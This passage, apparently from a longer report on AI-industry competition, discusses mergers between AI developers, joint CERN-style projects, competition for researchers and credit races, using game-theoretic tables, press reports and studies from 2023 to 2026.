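Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can act alone, the member most optimistic about acting decides for everyone, and is often the one who has made the largest error. If ten groups could each found a laboratory, and each had an independent 10% chance of badly overrating itself, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. The history of OpenAI's offshoots is consistent with this, but it can't show that any particular founder was wrong. Anthropic's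 defenders can also argue that the company encourages a "race to the top", in which rivals adopt better safety practices to compete with it.

The same self-confidence makes mergers hard to agree on. For example, two companies, A and B, might be level in the race and want the same future. Each thinks it would have an 80% chance of building AGI safely by itself, but that its rival would have only a 50% chance. Each also thinks a merger would raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points, whichever company was in charge.

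| What happens | Chance of a safe outcome in A's opinion | Chance of a safe outcome in B's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| They merge and A leads | 90% | 60% |
| They merge and B leads | 60% | 90% |
| They race | 65% | 65% |

Both companies want to merge, but each would rather race than let the other lead the merged company. Tossing a coin for the leadership would be better for both than racing, since each would expect a 75% chance of a safe outcome. But the loser of the toss would want to leave and race, because it would expect a 65% chance of a safe outcome from racing and only 60% under the other's leadership. An agreement would last only if the loser and its staff could not easily leave, or if neither company had sole control to begin with.

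### The merger that nearly happened

OpenAI and Anthropic briefly discussed a merger after OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. According to two people quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023), the board approached Amodei about replacing Altman and potentially merging the companies, and Amodei declined both. Palazzolo writes in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the proposed merger was part of an effort to persuade Amodei to take the job.

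Two board members later testified about this under oath. Helen Toner confirmed that the board had discussed both a merger and making Amodei chief executive, and called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", as Field and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial. Sutskever testified that Toner told the board about the idea that weekend, and that a call followed with Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister and co-founder Daniela. He said the leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began. He didn't know what the obstacles were.

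Accounts differ about whether the board or Anthropic made the first approach. According to press reports, the board approached Anthropic. Sutskever said he didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her, though he then described the proposal as Anthropic's. He heard about the first contact from Toner, so his testimony can't settle the question, but it is better evidence about the call, which he joined.

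Sutskever's account is also good evidence of his own opinion. He was "very unhappy" about the proposal, while the other board members were much more supportive, and he recalled Toner as the most supportive. When asked why he objected, he said, "I just didn't want to." Sutskever had lost confidence in Altman over doubts about Altman's honesty, and Anthropic's founders had tried to remove Altman years earlier, but this did not lead Sutskever to trust Anthropic's chief executive. If a shared worry were enough for people to recognise each other as allies, he should have been among the easiest to persuade.

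The board might not have been able to deliver the merger anyway. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology". Altman was back within five days. If the board had signed an agreement with Anthropic that weekend, it might have handed over OpenAI's name and some computers while most of the researchers kept competing from Microsoft. A promise to assist a rival has the same weakness, because a board can't guarantee that the company's employees will help.

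The proposal was also a poor test of the assist clause, because it came out of a leadership crisis and none of these accounts suggests that anyone thought Anthropic was close to AGI. It does show that people on both sides could imagine the two companies merging.

An episode from early 2026 shows how hard it is to judge a rival's values from its public positions. In February, Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted use of its models for military purposes. Sutskever praised it for not backing down, thought it significant that OpenAI "has taken a similar stance", and hoped that fierce competitors would put their differences aside in harder situations to come (The Verge's *Even Ilya Sutskever weighed in on the Anthropic-Pentagon situation* (2026)). On 28 February, OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Department of War. Desmarais describes OpenAI as filling the void Anthropic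 had left, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI may have believed that its agreement protected the same principles. But if similar stated values can lead one company to refuse the government's terms and another to sign an agreement, a company needs to know much more than a rival's stated values before sharing its research with that rival.

### Objections to merging

The most common objection is that a merger would concentrate too much power. At late-2026 rates, a combined OpenAI and Anthropic would have sales of about $150 billion a year and the two best public models. In his 2026 principles, Altman warns against a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence. He has also compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and his remedy is for nobody to have the ring. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had already promised both to avoid unduly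 concentrating power and to help a rival finish first, but it did not explain what it would do if the two promises conflicted.

Supporters of merging can reply that a race may also end with one company in control. If a small lead in AI turns out to be decisive, the winner could displace its competitors without having negotiated any limits on its power. Partners who merge beforehand can insist on limits while they still have bargaining power. This reply is good only if a lead would be decisive. Otherwise, competition is likely to keep power spread out, and a merger would give that up without any benefit in return.

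Formal limits may not hold, either. OpenAI's nonprofit board had clear authority to dismiss its chief executive and did so, but it could not sustain the decision against opposition from staff and investors. A merged company would be bigger and more valuable, and its directors would have even less chance of overruling the people who run it.

Another objection is that rivals check on one another. OpenAI and Anthropic found faults in each other's models in 2025, and each had a commercial reason to look hard. A worried employee can leave for a competitor, as Anthropic's founders in effect did. METR learns more by comparing several companies' models than by studying one. After a merger, fewer outsiders would understand the technology well enough to notice a problem.

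Having more companies doesn't always reduce the related risk of a single shared mistake. Suppose every new system has a fatal flaw, and each safety team misses it 10% of the time. Suppose also that the teams' errors are independent, and that any team that finds a flaw can stop the release.

| Arrangement | Chance that a fatal flaw gets out |
|---|---|
| Two companies, each checking only its own system | 19% |
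| Two companies, each system checked by both teams | 2% |
| One merged company, one system, one team | 10% |
| One merged company, one system, two separate teams | 1% |

If a disaster at either company hurts everyone, two companies working separately are more dangerous than one, because either could cause it. Variety helps only when one team can catch the other's mistakes in time. A merger would therefore be safest if it kept the two safety teams apart and gave each a veto. Managers would be tempted to combine the teams, since merging departments is a common way to save money. But teams that share offices, methods and a boss would tend to overlook the same flaws, and the risk would rise from 1% back towards 10%.

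A merger would also put people who had already chosen not to work together under one management. If the unhappiest of them left to found another company, there would soon be as many competitors as before, and the new company's founders would know the merged company's secrets.

### A joint project that nobody owns

Many of these objections apply to one company absorbing another. Some researchers have instead proposed a jointly governed project, usually modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954 to build machines that few of them could have afforded alone. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and richer members pay more. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results.

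CERN also shows how one project can preserve independent checks. Separate teams designed and run its two big general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, which share CERN's largest accelerator. In 2012 both teams announced that they had found a new particle, the Higgs boson. Physicists were much more confident in the result because two groups had found it with different equipment. An AI project could likewise have separate teams test each model while sharing the same computers.

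Proposals for AI differ mainly in how much the joint project would do. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) consider a joint project that would work only on safety, with plenty of computing power and access to the leading companies' models. It would not require anyone to stop competing. They acknowledge that companies might refuse to share their models, and that the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies building the dangerous systems. Those researchers might do better work at the joint project but have less influence on what the companies release.

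*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes much further. It proposes a single secure international facility for building the most advanced AI and a worldwide ban on building it anywhere else. In principle this would end the race, because only one project would remain. It would also concentrate power more than any other proposal here, so the plan would depend almost entirely on whether the member governments could control the facility and trust each other to enforce the ban. If they could do that, they might also be able to enforce a simple limit on everyone's development without a joint facility.

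The comparison with CERN fails in several ways. CERN's research had no commercial market, so its members gave up no revenue by working together. CERN can publish almost everything it learns, whereas a project that published a dangerous model would defeat its own purpose. CERN is also slow. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine first ran in 2008. That pace might be welcome in a project with no competitors, but if a joint project still had rivals, they would overtake it long before it finished.

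Joint governance handles the disagreement between companies A and B better than an ordinary merger because neither has to accept the other as leader. In the example, both would prefer joint control to racing if each thought it had more than a 65% chance of ending safely. But they would have to stay in the arrangement when they disagreed, and founders of AI companies have so far tended to leave.

Cost might keep AI developers working together when trust is not enough. CERN's members did not have to share values to see that a large accelerator was cheaper to buy jointly. The leading AI developers can still raise enough money to build separately, though some already rent computers from a competitor. If the next generation of systems costs more than any one of them can raise, they will have a commercial reason to build together, and they may choose the partners with the most money rather than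 those with the closest values.

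## Competition for researchers

Any agreement between AI developers, from a joint safety project to a merger, depends on researchers who can leave if they dislike it. Few people have experience training frontier models, and developers bid against each other to hire them.

### Why a few people matter so much

Training a frontier model requires many decisions that theory can't settle, such as which data to use and how to rescue a run that has started to go wrong. People learn to make these decisions by working on very expensive runs, and companies rarely publish their failures. The few people with this experience can determine how fast a company's models improve and whether other good people want to join, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

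The cost of computing helps explain what companies will pay researchers. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing and one researcher finds a way to get the same results with 2% less computing, the company saves $200 million a year. Nobody knows in advance who will find the next saving, so companies bid for people who have found one before.

The wider market for AI staff has also become more concentrated. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records to trace moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10% of firms that hired the most AI staff from other firms made 73% of such hires in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. But in an average year, 27% of the best-connected American firms dropped out of the leading group for AI staff, compared with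 about 10% for other staff. These figures cover anyone with an AI-related job, including people at banks and supermarkets, so they are only a rough guide to competition between frontier developers.

Money is the most visible thing developers offer researchers. By 2025, the best researchers were getting pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). Computing power matters too, because researchers can't test ideas about very large models on a small cluster. Universities can't match the pay or the computing power. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, gives roughly this explanation in its title.

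Researchers who come from universities often want to keep publishing. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some commercially sensitive papers to stop competitors from benefiting. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google."

The influence of mission on researchers' choices is harder to measure. Fore writes in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, and that Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that AI workers put money first.

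### Meta's 2025 hiring campaign

In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began recruiting for a new superintelligence laboratory after the company's Llama 4 model had a disappointing reception. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* recounts that Meta invested $14.3 billion in Alexandr Wang's company, Scale AI, to hire Wang to lead the laboratory and to bring in members of his team.

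The figures for individual researchers are much less certain. Sam Altman said in June that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That is nearly six times the median pay of a chief executive at a large American company, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) puts at $17.1 million. According to a transcript quoted by Siegler, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told his staff that Altman's claim was "just a lie". Bosworth said that Meta was paying a premium for a few leadership roles, and that the $100 million combined several kinds of pay.

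*Wired* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had offered some researchers up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. At least ten such offers went to people at OpenAI, according to The Decoder (2025). Some recipients stayed where they were. The best-known figure for a completed deal is $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, who came from Apple. Fortune (2025) attributed that figure to a Bloomberg report, and neither Meta nor Pang published the contract.

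Reporters could establish which researchers had moved more easily than they could establish what those researchers were paid. Four researchers, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, left OpenAI for Meta in late June, according to Fortune. Trapit Bansal and three people from OpenAI's Zurich office had already left for Meta. One of the three, Lucas Beyer, wrote that they had not received $100 million signing bonuses and called the rumour "fake news", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*.

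OpenAI responded by giving staff more stock, letting them earn it sooner and paying retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic's staff, saying it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached, as OODA Loop reported. Anthropic could probably keep its staff without matching the offers because its own shares were rising fast.

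### Who stayed and who left

Two firms have published figures that allow a rough comparison. Just before Meta's campaign, SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, measured how many recruits were still at each company after two years. Zeki Data, a British firm whose figures Nolan reports, counted how many researchers and engineers each company hired for every one who left. Its figures are for 2025, except Google DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026.

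| Company | Recruits still there after two years | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

If people leave at a steady rate, the first column means Anthropic was losing about 11% of its recruits a year and OpenAI about 18%. The ratio in the second column depends heavily on how fast a company is growing. A company that loses 100 people a year has a ratio of 22 if it hires 2,200 and 2 if it hires 200, even though its staff are equally loyal. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has more than doubled each year since 2022, so its ratio overstates how well it keeps people.

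Even so, DeepMind has become less attractive. It was hiring about 12 people for every departure in 2023. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June it lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a day of each other. OpenAI has lost people too. According to 凤凰网's *华人研究员接连离职、GPT-6.2口碑失守* (2026), reports emerged in November that Wang Ruochen, who had led work on ChatGPT's voice feature, had left and returned to China, three weeks after the physicist Yin Xi announced he was leaving. News that Yin was joining had come out only in May.

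Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November gave its staff a new reason to consider leaving. At the offer price, its 5,300 employees held shares worth about $232 billion, or $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*). If that total includes the seven founders, who are together worth about $139 billion, everyone else averages about $17.5 million. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings.

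Employees who resign normally keep the shares they have already earned, so limits on selling those shares don't keep them at work. Only the shares they have yet to earn give them a reason to stay. The listing also weakens one of Anthropic's attractions, since Nolan's sources at DeepMind mentioned the appeal of stock in companies that had not yet listed. OpenAI can still offer such stock. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To an Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised that question on the day of the listing, and two weeks later it was too early to answer.

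### When one company slows down

Suppose companies A and B each have 500 researchers and each advance at a speed of 100. A decides to slow down by 20% so that its safety work can keep up. Some of A's researchers joined to work on the most powerful models, so B can now recruit them more easily. If 50 of them move to B, and speed is proportional to the number of researchers, A's speed falls to 72 and B's rises to 110. The leading company is now advancing faster than either company was before A slowed down. A also becomes less attractive to researchers, so more may leave.

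This probably exaggerates the effect, because B's new researchers would have to share its computers with its existing ones. Staff may also leave for the opposite reason. Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned in September because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (经叔, 2026) quotes him as saying he might be really afraid of the models Anthropic was about to train. One OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives must prioritise safety to keep top researchers.

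Nobody knows which group is larger. Many AI company employees signed the summer's petition for pacing, but a signature doesn't show how someone would respond to a large offer from a faster rival. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which is a rough test. If many of its researchers leave for faster companies in early 2027, the worry will look well founded, although the listing will make it hard to tell why they left.

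### Ideas, grudges and friendships

Researchers who change jobs are not allowed to take code or documents with them, but they still remember which experiments failed. Suppose developer A is four months ahead of developer B, and B is about to spend two months on an approach that A has already found useless. One recruit from A who warns B against it could cut A's lead in half.

Economists have some evidence that knowledge moves this way. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) treats two American firms as linked if one has hired an AI worker from the other in the past five years, and finds that firms with flat hierarchies and lean methods spread the most useful knowledge. Li and colleagues found that when a firm moved one standard deviation closer to the centre of the network of AI staff moves, its value was about 2% higher the following year, even after accounting for the size of its workforce.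 Successful firms also attract more staff, so hiring may not have caused all of that difference. If knowledge does spread through hiring, that would help explain why, as Amodei says, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

A short lead leaves a careful company with less time for safety work before its rivals catch up, but it also makes racing less rewarding. If departing staff gave away enough of the winner's advantage, the prisoner's dilemma described earlier would become an assurance game, in which companies would cooperate if they trusted each other to do the same. Companies can try to keep their advantage by becoming more secretive, as DeepMind did with its embargo, but this would make it harder for rivals to see whether they were keeping to an agreed pace.

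Poaching also makes rival leaders angry. In a memo leaked to *Wired* in June 2025, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described feeling "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something." TBPN Digest (2025) reports that Meta had by then recruited about 20 senior researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Such anger could matter a great deal when trust is close to the minimum needed for cooperation. In the assurance game, a company that is 70% sure its rival will be careful should be careful too, but if poaching reduces its confidence to 60%, it should race.

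The developers' behaviour since then suggests they can tolerate a good deal of poaching. Meta and OpenAI both gave METR access to their internal models in early 2026, less than a year after the raids, although this required trust in METR more than in each other. DeepMind's case is stronger evidence, because 39% of the researchers and engineers who left it in the year to August went to Anthropic or OpenAI, yet by September all three companies were working together on safety.

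Staff moves can make cooperation between companies easier. A researcher who has worked with someone at a rival company can phone them about a strange test result, and has some idea whether to believe the answer. When Coxon publicly criticised Anthropic's safety practices, several people still working there endorsed his concerns. But knowing someone well doesn't always lead to trust, and Anthropic's founders distrusted Altman because of their years working with him.

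Departing staff could also help expose a company that breaks an agreement. Suppose 1,000 people know that their company is secretly training models faster than it promised, and 11% of them leave each year. If one leaver in 50 is willing to report it, there will be about two reports a year. A rival could expect to learn of the breach within about six months, soon enough to support pacing in many of the cases in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Confidentiality agreements make such reports less likely, as do contracts that require leavers to promise not to criticise the company if they want to keep shares they have already earned. OpenAI used such contracts until May 2024, when the news site Vox exposed them and OpenAI dropped them.

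### What staff can make a company do

OpenAI's employees showed their power in November 2023. Three days after the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, signed it.

The employees' threat to leave worked because it was easy to carry out. Microsoft had promised all of them jobs, and it already had the computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. If they had gone, the board would have controlled a company with almost nobody left to develop its models. The employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

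A board that signed a merger or agreed to a pause could face the same threat. But the 2023 letter is weak evidence that staff would oppose a slowdown. The board had accused Altman of not being consistently candid, without giving details, and had not asked anyone to accept slower progress for safety. Employees may have thought the board was incompetent.

In 2026, staff used their influence mainly to push for more caution. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI says its positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. It has also set limits on dissent, dismissing three employees in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

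Curi concludes that any deal between the companies will have to satisfy their top scientists. Anthropic's employees also have some formal power. Together with the founders, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Researchers' power over their employers may not last. METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. As AI systems do more of the research, a company can lose more people without slowing down, so it has less to fear from threats to resign. Researchers who want their employers to agree to pacing therefore have a reason to press for it soon.

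### Do safety researchers move differently?

No published dataset compares the job moves of safety researchers with those of other AI staff. Zeki's figures group people by technical field, and SignalFire's cover whole companies. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds that people who leave with an interest in safety tend to go to Anthropic or to new ventures, but it is based on the careers of notable individuals.

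The best available number comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who estimated in August 2024 that the company's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year (Fortune, 2024). At the rate SignalFire's figures imply for OpenAI's recruits, only about four would have left. This is one person's estimate about a small group, and OpenAI had disbanded its main long-term safety team that May, so it may be a poor guide to how often safety researchers leave in normal times.

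Later departures have been few but conspicuous. Safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company merged its safety and research teams (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). People who resign over safety often explain themselves in public, while those who leave for more money rarely do, so news reports probably exaggerate the difference. The categories also overlap, since Coxon, whose resignation was the most widely noticed of the year, wasn't a safety researcher.

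If worried researchers gather at one company, cooperation could suffer even if that company becomes very careful. Suppose two companies each have 100 employees who would object loudly to skipping a safety test. If 80 of them leave the first company for the second, the second has 180 and the first has 20. The second company probably gains little, since 100 people were already objecting to its managers, while the first loses most of its internal opposition. This could weaken an agreement to pace development, because both companies need to keep to it.

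### Why the companies can't agree to stop poaching

Silicon Valley companies have agreed before not to hire each other's staff, and those agreements were illegal. A similar agreement among AI developers would otherwise seem to solve several of these problems, because a company could slow down without losing researchers to its rivals, and the companies' leaders would have one less source of conflict.

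In 2005, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told colleagues that Steve Jobs of Apple had phoned him about Google's attempts to recruit Apple engineers and had warned that "if you hire a single one of these people that means war." Apple and Google later agreed not to cold-call each other's employees, and several other pairs of companies made similar deals. In September 2010, the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over these agreements. It argued that they were illegal in themselves, because they stopped companies from competing for staff and were not needed for any legitimate joint work. The six companies settled the same day and promised that for five years they would not make such agreements.

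The government's case brought employees no money, so they filed their own suit, which covered about 64,000 people. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled for $20 million. The other four companies offered $324.5 million, which the judge rejected as too low, and in 2015 she approved a settlement of $415 million. That is about $6,500 a person before legal fees. AI researchers now earn far more than that, so a similar agreement today could cost AI companies much more. Since 2016 the Justice Department has also warned that it may prosecute such agreements as crimes.

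A company may legally decide not to recruit from a rival, as long as the two haven't agreed on it. The 2010 settlement also allowed limits on recruitment that were reasonably necessary for a genuine collaboration. If OpenAI and Anthropic each lent ten researchers to a joint safety project, for example, they might be able to promise not to hire each other's researchers from the project while it lasted. The project would not justify a promise that covered their whole workforces.

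Since 1872, California law has voided nearly all non-compete clauses, which forbid staff to join a competitor. The exceptions are mainly for people who sell a business. A law that took effect in 2024 extended the ban to contracts signed in other states. Companies in California can still protect trade secrets and reward people for staying, which is partly why they rely so heavily on shares that staff earn over several years.

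British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's legitimate interests. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using such clauses for some of its staff in Britain. Former employees said that six-month clauses were common, including for people working on Gemini, and that some senior researchers had to wait a year. They received their salaries while they waited. Google said that it used the clauses selectively and that its contracts were in line with the market.

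| | California | Google DeepMind in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Can the employer enforce a non-compete? | Almost never | Yes, if a court finds it reasonable |
| Wait before joining a competitor | None | Often six months, up to a year for some senior staff |
| Pay during the wait | Does not apply | Salary continues |

When American developers are only a few months apart, much of what a researcher knows could be out of date after a year away, so long noncompete periods protect a company's lead. They might also slow the whole field slightly by keeping skilled people idle. But they make a job less attractive. In 2022–23, DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Its noncompete clauses did not prevent this decline, though new competitors and the limits on publishing probably contributed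 more to it than the clauses did.

### If every company slowed together

It is plausible that competition for researchers makes pacing impossible for a company that slows down alone. The claim is much weaker if all the leading companies slow down together, because a researcher who wants to move faster then has no faster leading company to join. Adding a third company, C, to the earlier example shows the difference. All three start at a speed of 100, and any company that slows down drops to 80.

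| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A slows, and 10% of its staff move to B | 72 | 110 | 100 |
| All three slow, and 10% of A's staff still move to B | 72 | 88 | 80 |
| A and B slow, and 10% of each one's staff move to C | 72 | 72 | 120 |

In the second case, poaching still helps B, but even B is slower than it was at the start. If the agreement set a maximum speed of 80, B would gain no speed by hiring A's researchers and would have less reason to offer them very high pay. Researchers might still move for money, or because they disliked their managers, without undermining the agreement.

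The third case is the worst, because the agreement has sent researchers to the one company that didn't sign it. An agreement therefore has to include every company that could attract many of these researchers and give them enough computing power. New companies can attract famous people, but most would have to rent or buy a huge number of chips before they could overtake the signatories.

Chinese developers are harder to include. Amodei puts them six to twelve months behind the Americans. Language, family ties and politics would keep many researchers in America from joining them, but some would go. There are unconfirmed reports that Wang will join the Chinese technology company Tencent, and researchers like him could help Chinese developers catch up while the Americans held back.

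Slower growth might also reduce the value of everyone's shares. At the offer price, a 10% fall would cost Anthropic's employees an average of $4.4 million each, so even those who don't want to leave have a reason to oppose an agreement. They could not avoid the loss by moving to another company that had also agreed to slow down, but they could press their own company not to sign.

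## Prestige and the wish to be first

Founders and researchers also compete for credit, most of which goes to whoever builds AGI first. This makes cooperation harder, because rivals who would accept an equal share of the money have no obvious way to divide the credit.

### The priority rule

Scientists have competed to be first for centuries. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists own nothing in a discovery except the recognition for making it. Under a custom called the priority rule, that recognition goes to whoever publishes first. Newton and Leibniz fought over credit for calculus. In the 1980s, the American and French governments had to intervene in a dispute between Robert Gallo and Luc Montagnier over who had discovered HIV.

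The rule encourages people to publish, because a scientist who keeps a discovery private gets no credit for it. But it also encourages them to hurry, and to hide unfinished work from anyone who might finish it sooner. Charles Darwin complained that crediting each species to its first describer rewarded "hasty and careless work".

### How racing affects quality

The best measurements of this effect come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) used a public archive that scores every structure on objective measures, such as how detailed the experimental data are.

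Proteins that many scientists want to understand are likely to attract several teams. To identify them, Hill and Stein predicted how often other researchers would cite the finished work, using only facts that a scientist could know before starting, such as the species a protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with structures at the 10th.

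High-potential structures were about 60% more likely than low-potential ones to be the subject of a race. Teams took about 1.8 years to get from data to finished structure for low-potential proteins, and about two and a half months less for high-potential ones. The quality of the high-potential structures was also 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein checked whether important proteins might simply be harder to solve by comparing ordinary laboratories with publicly funded groups whose job was to map as many proteins as possible. The public groups published papers on only about 20% of their structures, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they had less reason to care about being first. Both did work of similar quality on low-potential proteins, but the ordinary laboratories did noticeably worse on high-potential ones. The comparison suggests that competition alone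 cut more than four months from the work on high-potential proteins and lowered its quality by about 0.4 standard deviations.

Later teams repaired most of the damage, but they usually had to repeat the experiment, and the first improvement took three years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### What the loser loses

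Scientists lose less by coming second than they fear. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races in structural biology in which teams had independently finished the same structure before either could see the other's. The losing paper got 21% fewer citations than the winner, or 44% of the pair's total. The structural biologists they surveyed expected a penalty of 59%. They also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. Scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not", Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025).

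The division of credit can determine whether rivals cooperate. In the assurance game described earlier, a company gets 4 points if both companies are careful and 3 if it races against a careful rival. Suppose the companies also compete for prestige. If both are careful, each has an even chance of coming first, so each expects half of the prestige. A company that races alone is sure to get the winner's share. If the prestige is worth enough points, racing against a careful rival becomes the better choice, and the game turns into a prisoner's dilemma.

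| Winner's and loser's shares of the credit | Prestige needed to make racing pay |
|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | More than 2 points |
| 71% and 29%, as the biologists expected | More than about 5 points |
| 56% and 44%, as Hill and Stein measured | More than about 17 points |
| 50% and 50% | No amount is enough |

Companies' beliefs about how credit is divided matter as much as how it is actually divided. Companies that believe, even wrongly, that the winner takes all the credit will race for a fairly small amount of it.

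### From protein laboratories to AI companies

Hill and Stein set out conditions under which racing should lower quality in other fields. Researchers have to agree on which goals matter, they have to lose out by coming second, and quality has to depend more on steady effort than on lucky breakthroughs. Safety testing at AI companies probably meets these conditions, since the companies pursue many of the same goals and longer testing generally finds more problems. Hill and Stein also surveyed about 8,200 scientists. When the survey described a project as highly competitive, scientists in every field expected to finish it sooner, and those in most fields expected to do fewer quality checks.

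Nobody can repeat the main study with AI companies, because no archive scores AI models for safety as objectively as the study's archive scores proteins. AI companies also race for revenue, so it would be hard to tell how much of their haste was due to prestige. Haste could also do more damage in AI, since a dangerous model could do permanent harm, whereas another team can redo a poor protein structure for about $120,000. The study is good evidence that people cut corners for credit even when little money is at stake, but we can't tell from it how much AI companies do so.

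### The olympiad announcements

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Both scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Google had entered officially and waited for the organisers to certify its result. OpenAI had not entered, but it announced its result on Saturday 19 July, two days before Google, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

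Harmonic, a smaller AI company, wrote that the olympiad's board had asked the official entrants to hold their results until 28 July. OpenAI's post led Google to bring its announcement forward, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both sides in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Demis Hassabis said Google had respected the board's original request and now had permission to publish. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the organiser he spoke to had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the closing ceremony, which it did. Both accounts can be true because OpenAI wasn't part of the official group, but a shared announcement date is only useful if everyone with something to announce has agreed to it.

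OpenAI said it would not release a model this good at mathematics for several months, so it had no new product to sell that weekend. Judging from the timing, its motive was probably reputation.

In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu were the first to announce perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* quotes Xiaohongshu as stressing that no language model had done this before "under the IMO's official judging process". If official judging makes being first more impressive, companies have a reason to submit to it.

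### The race to solve a famous problem

A more bitter dispute began in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI released a proof that a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit, when a smooth external force acts on it. It also released a formal version of the proof that a computer can check.

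Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working privately on related problems for about a year. They used both companies' models, without official backing from either employer. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives this sequence, based on the two sides' own accounts:

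| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain key results on two related sets of fluid equations |
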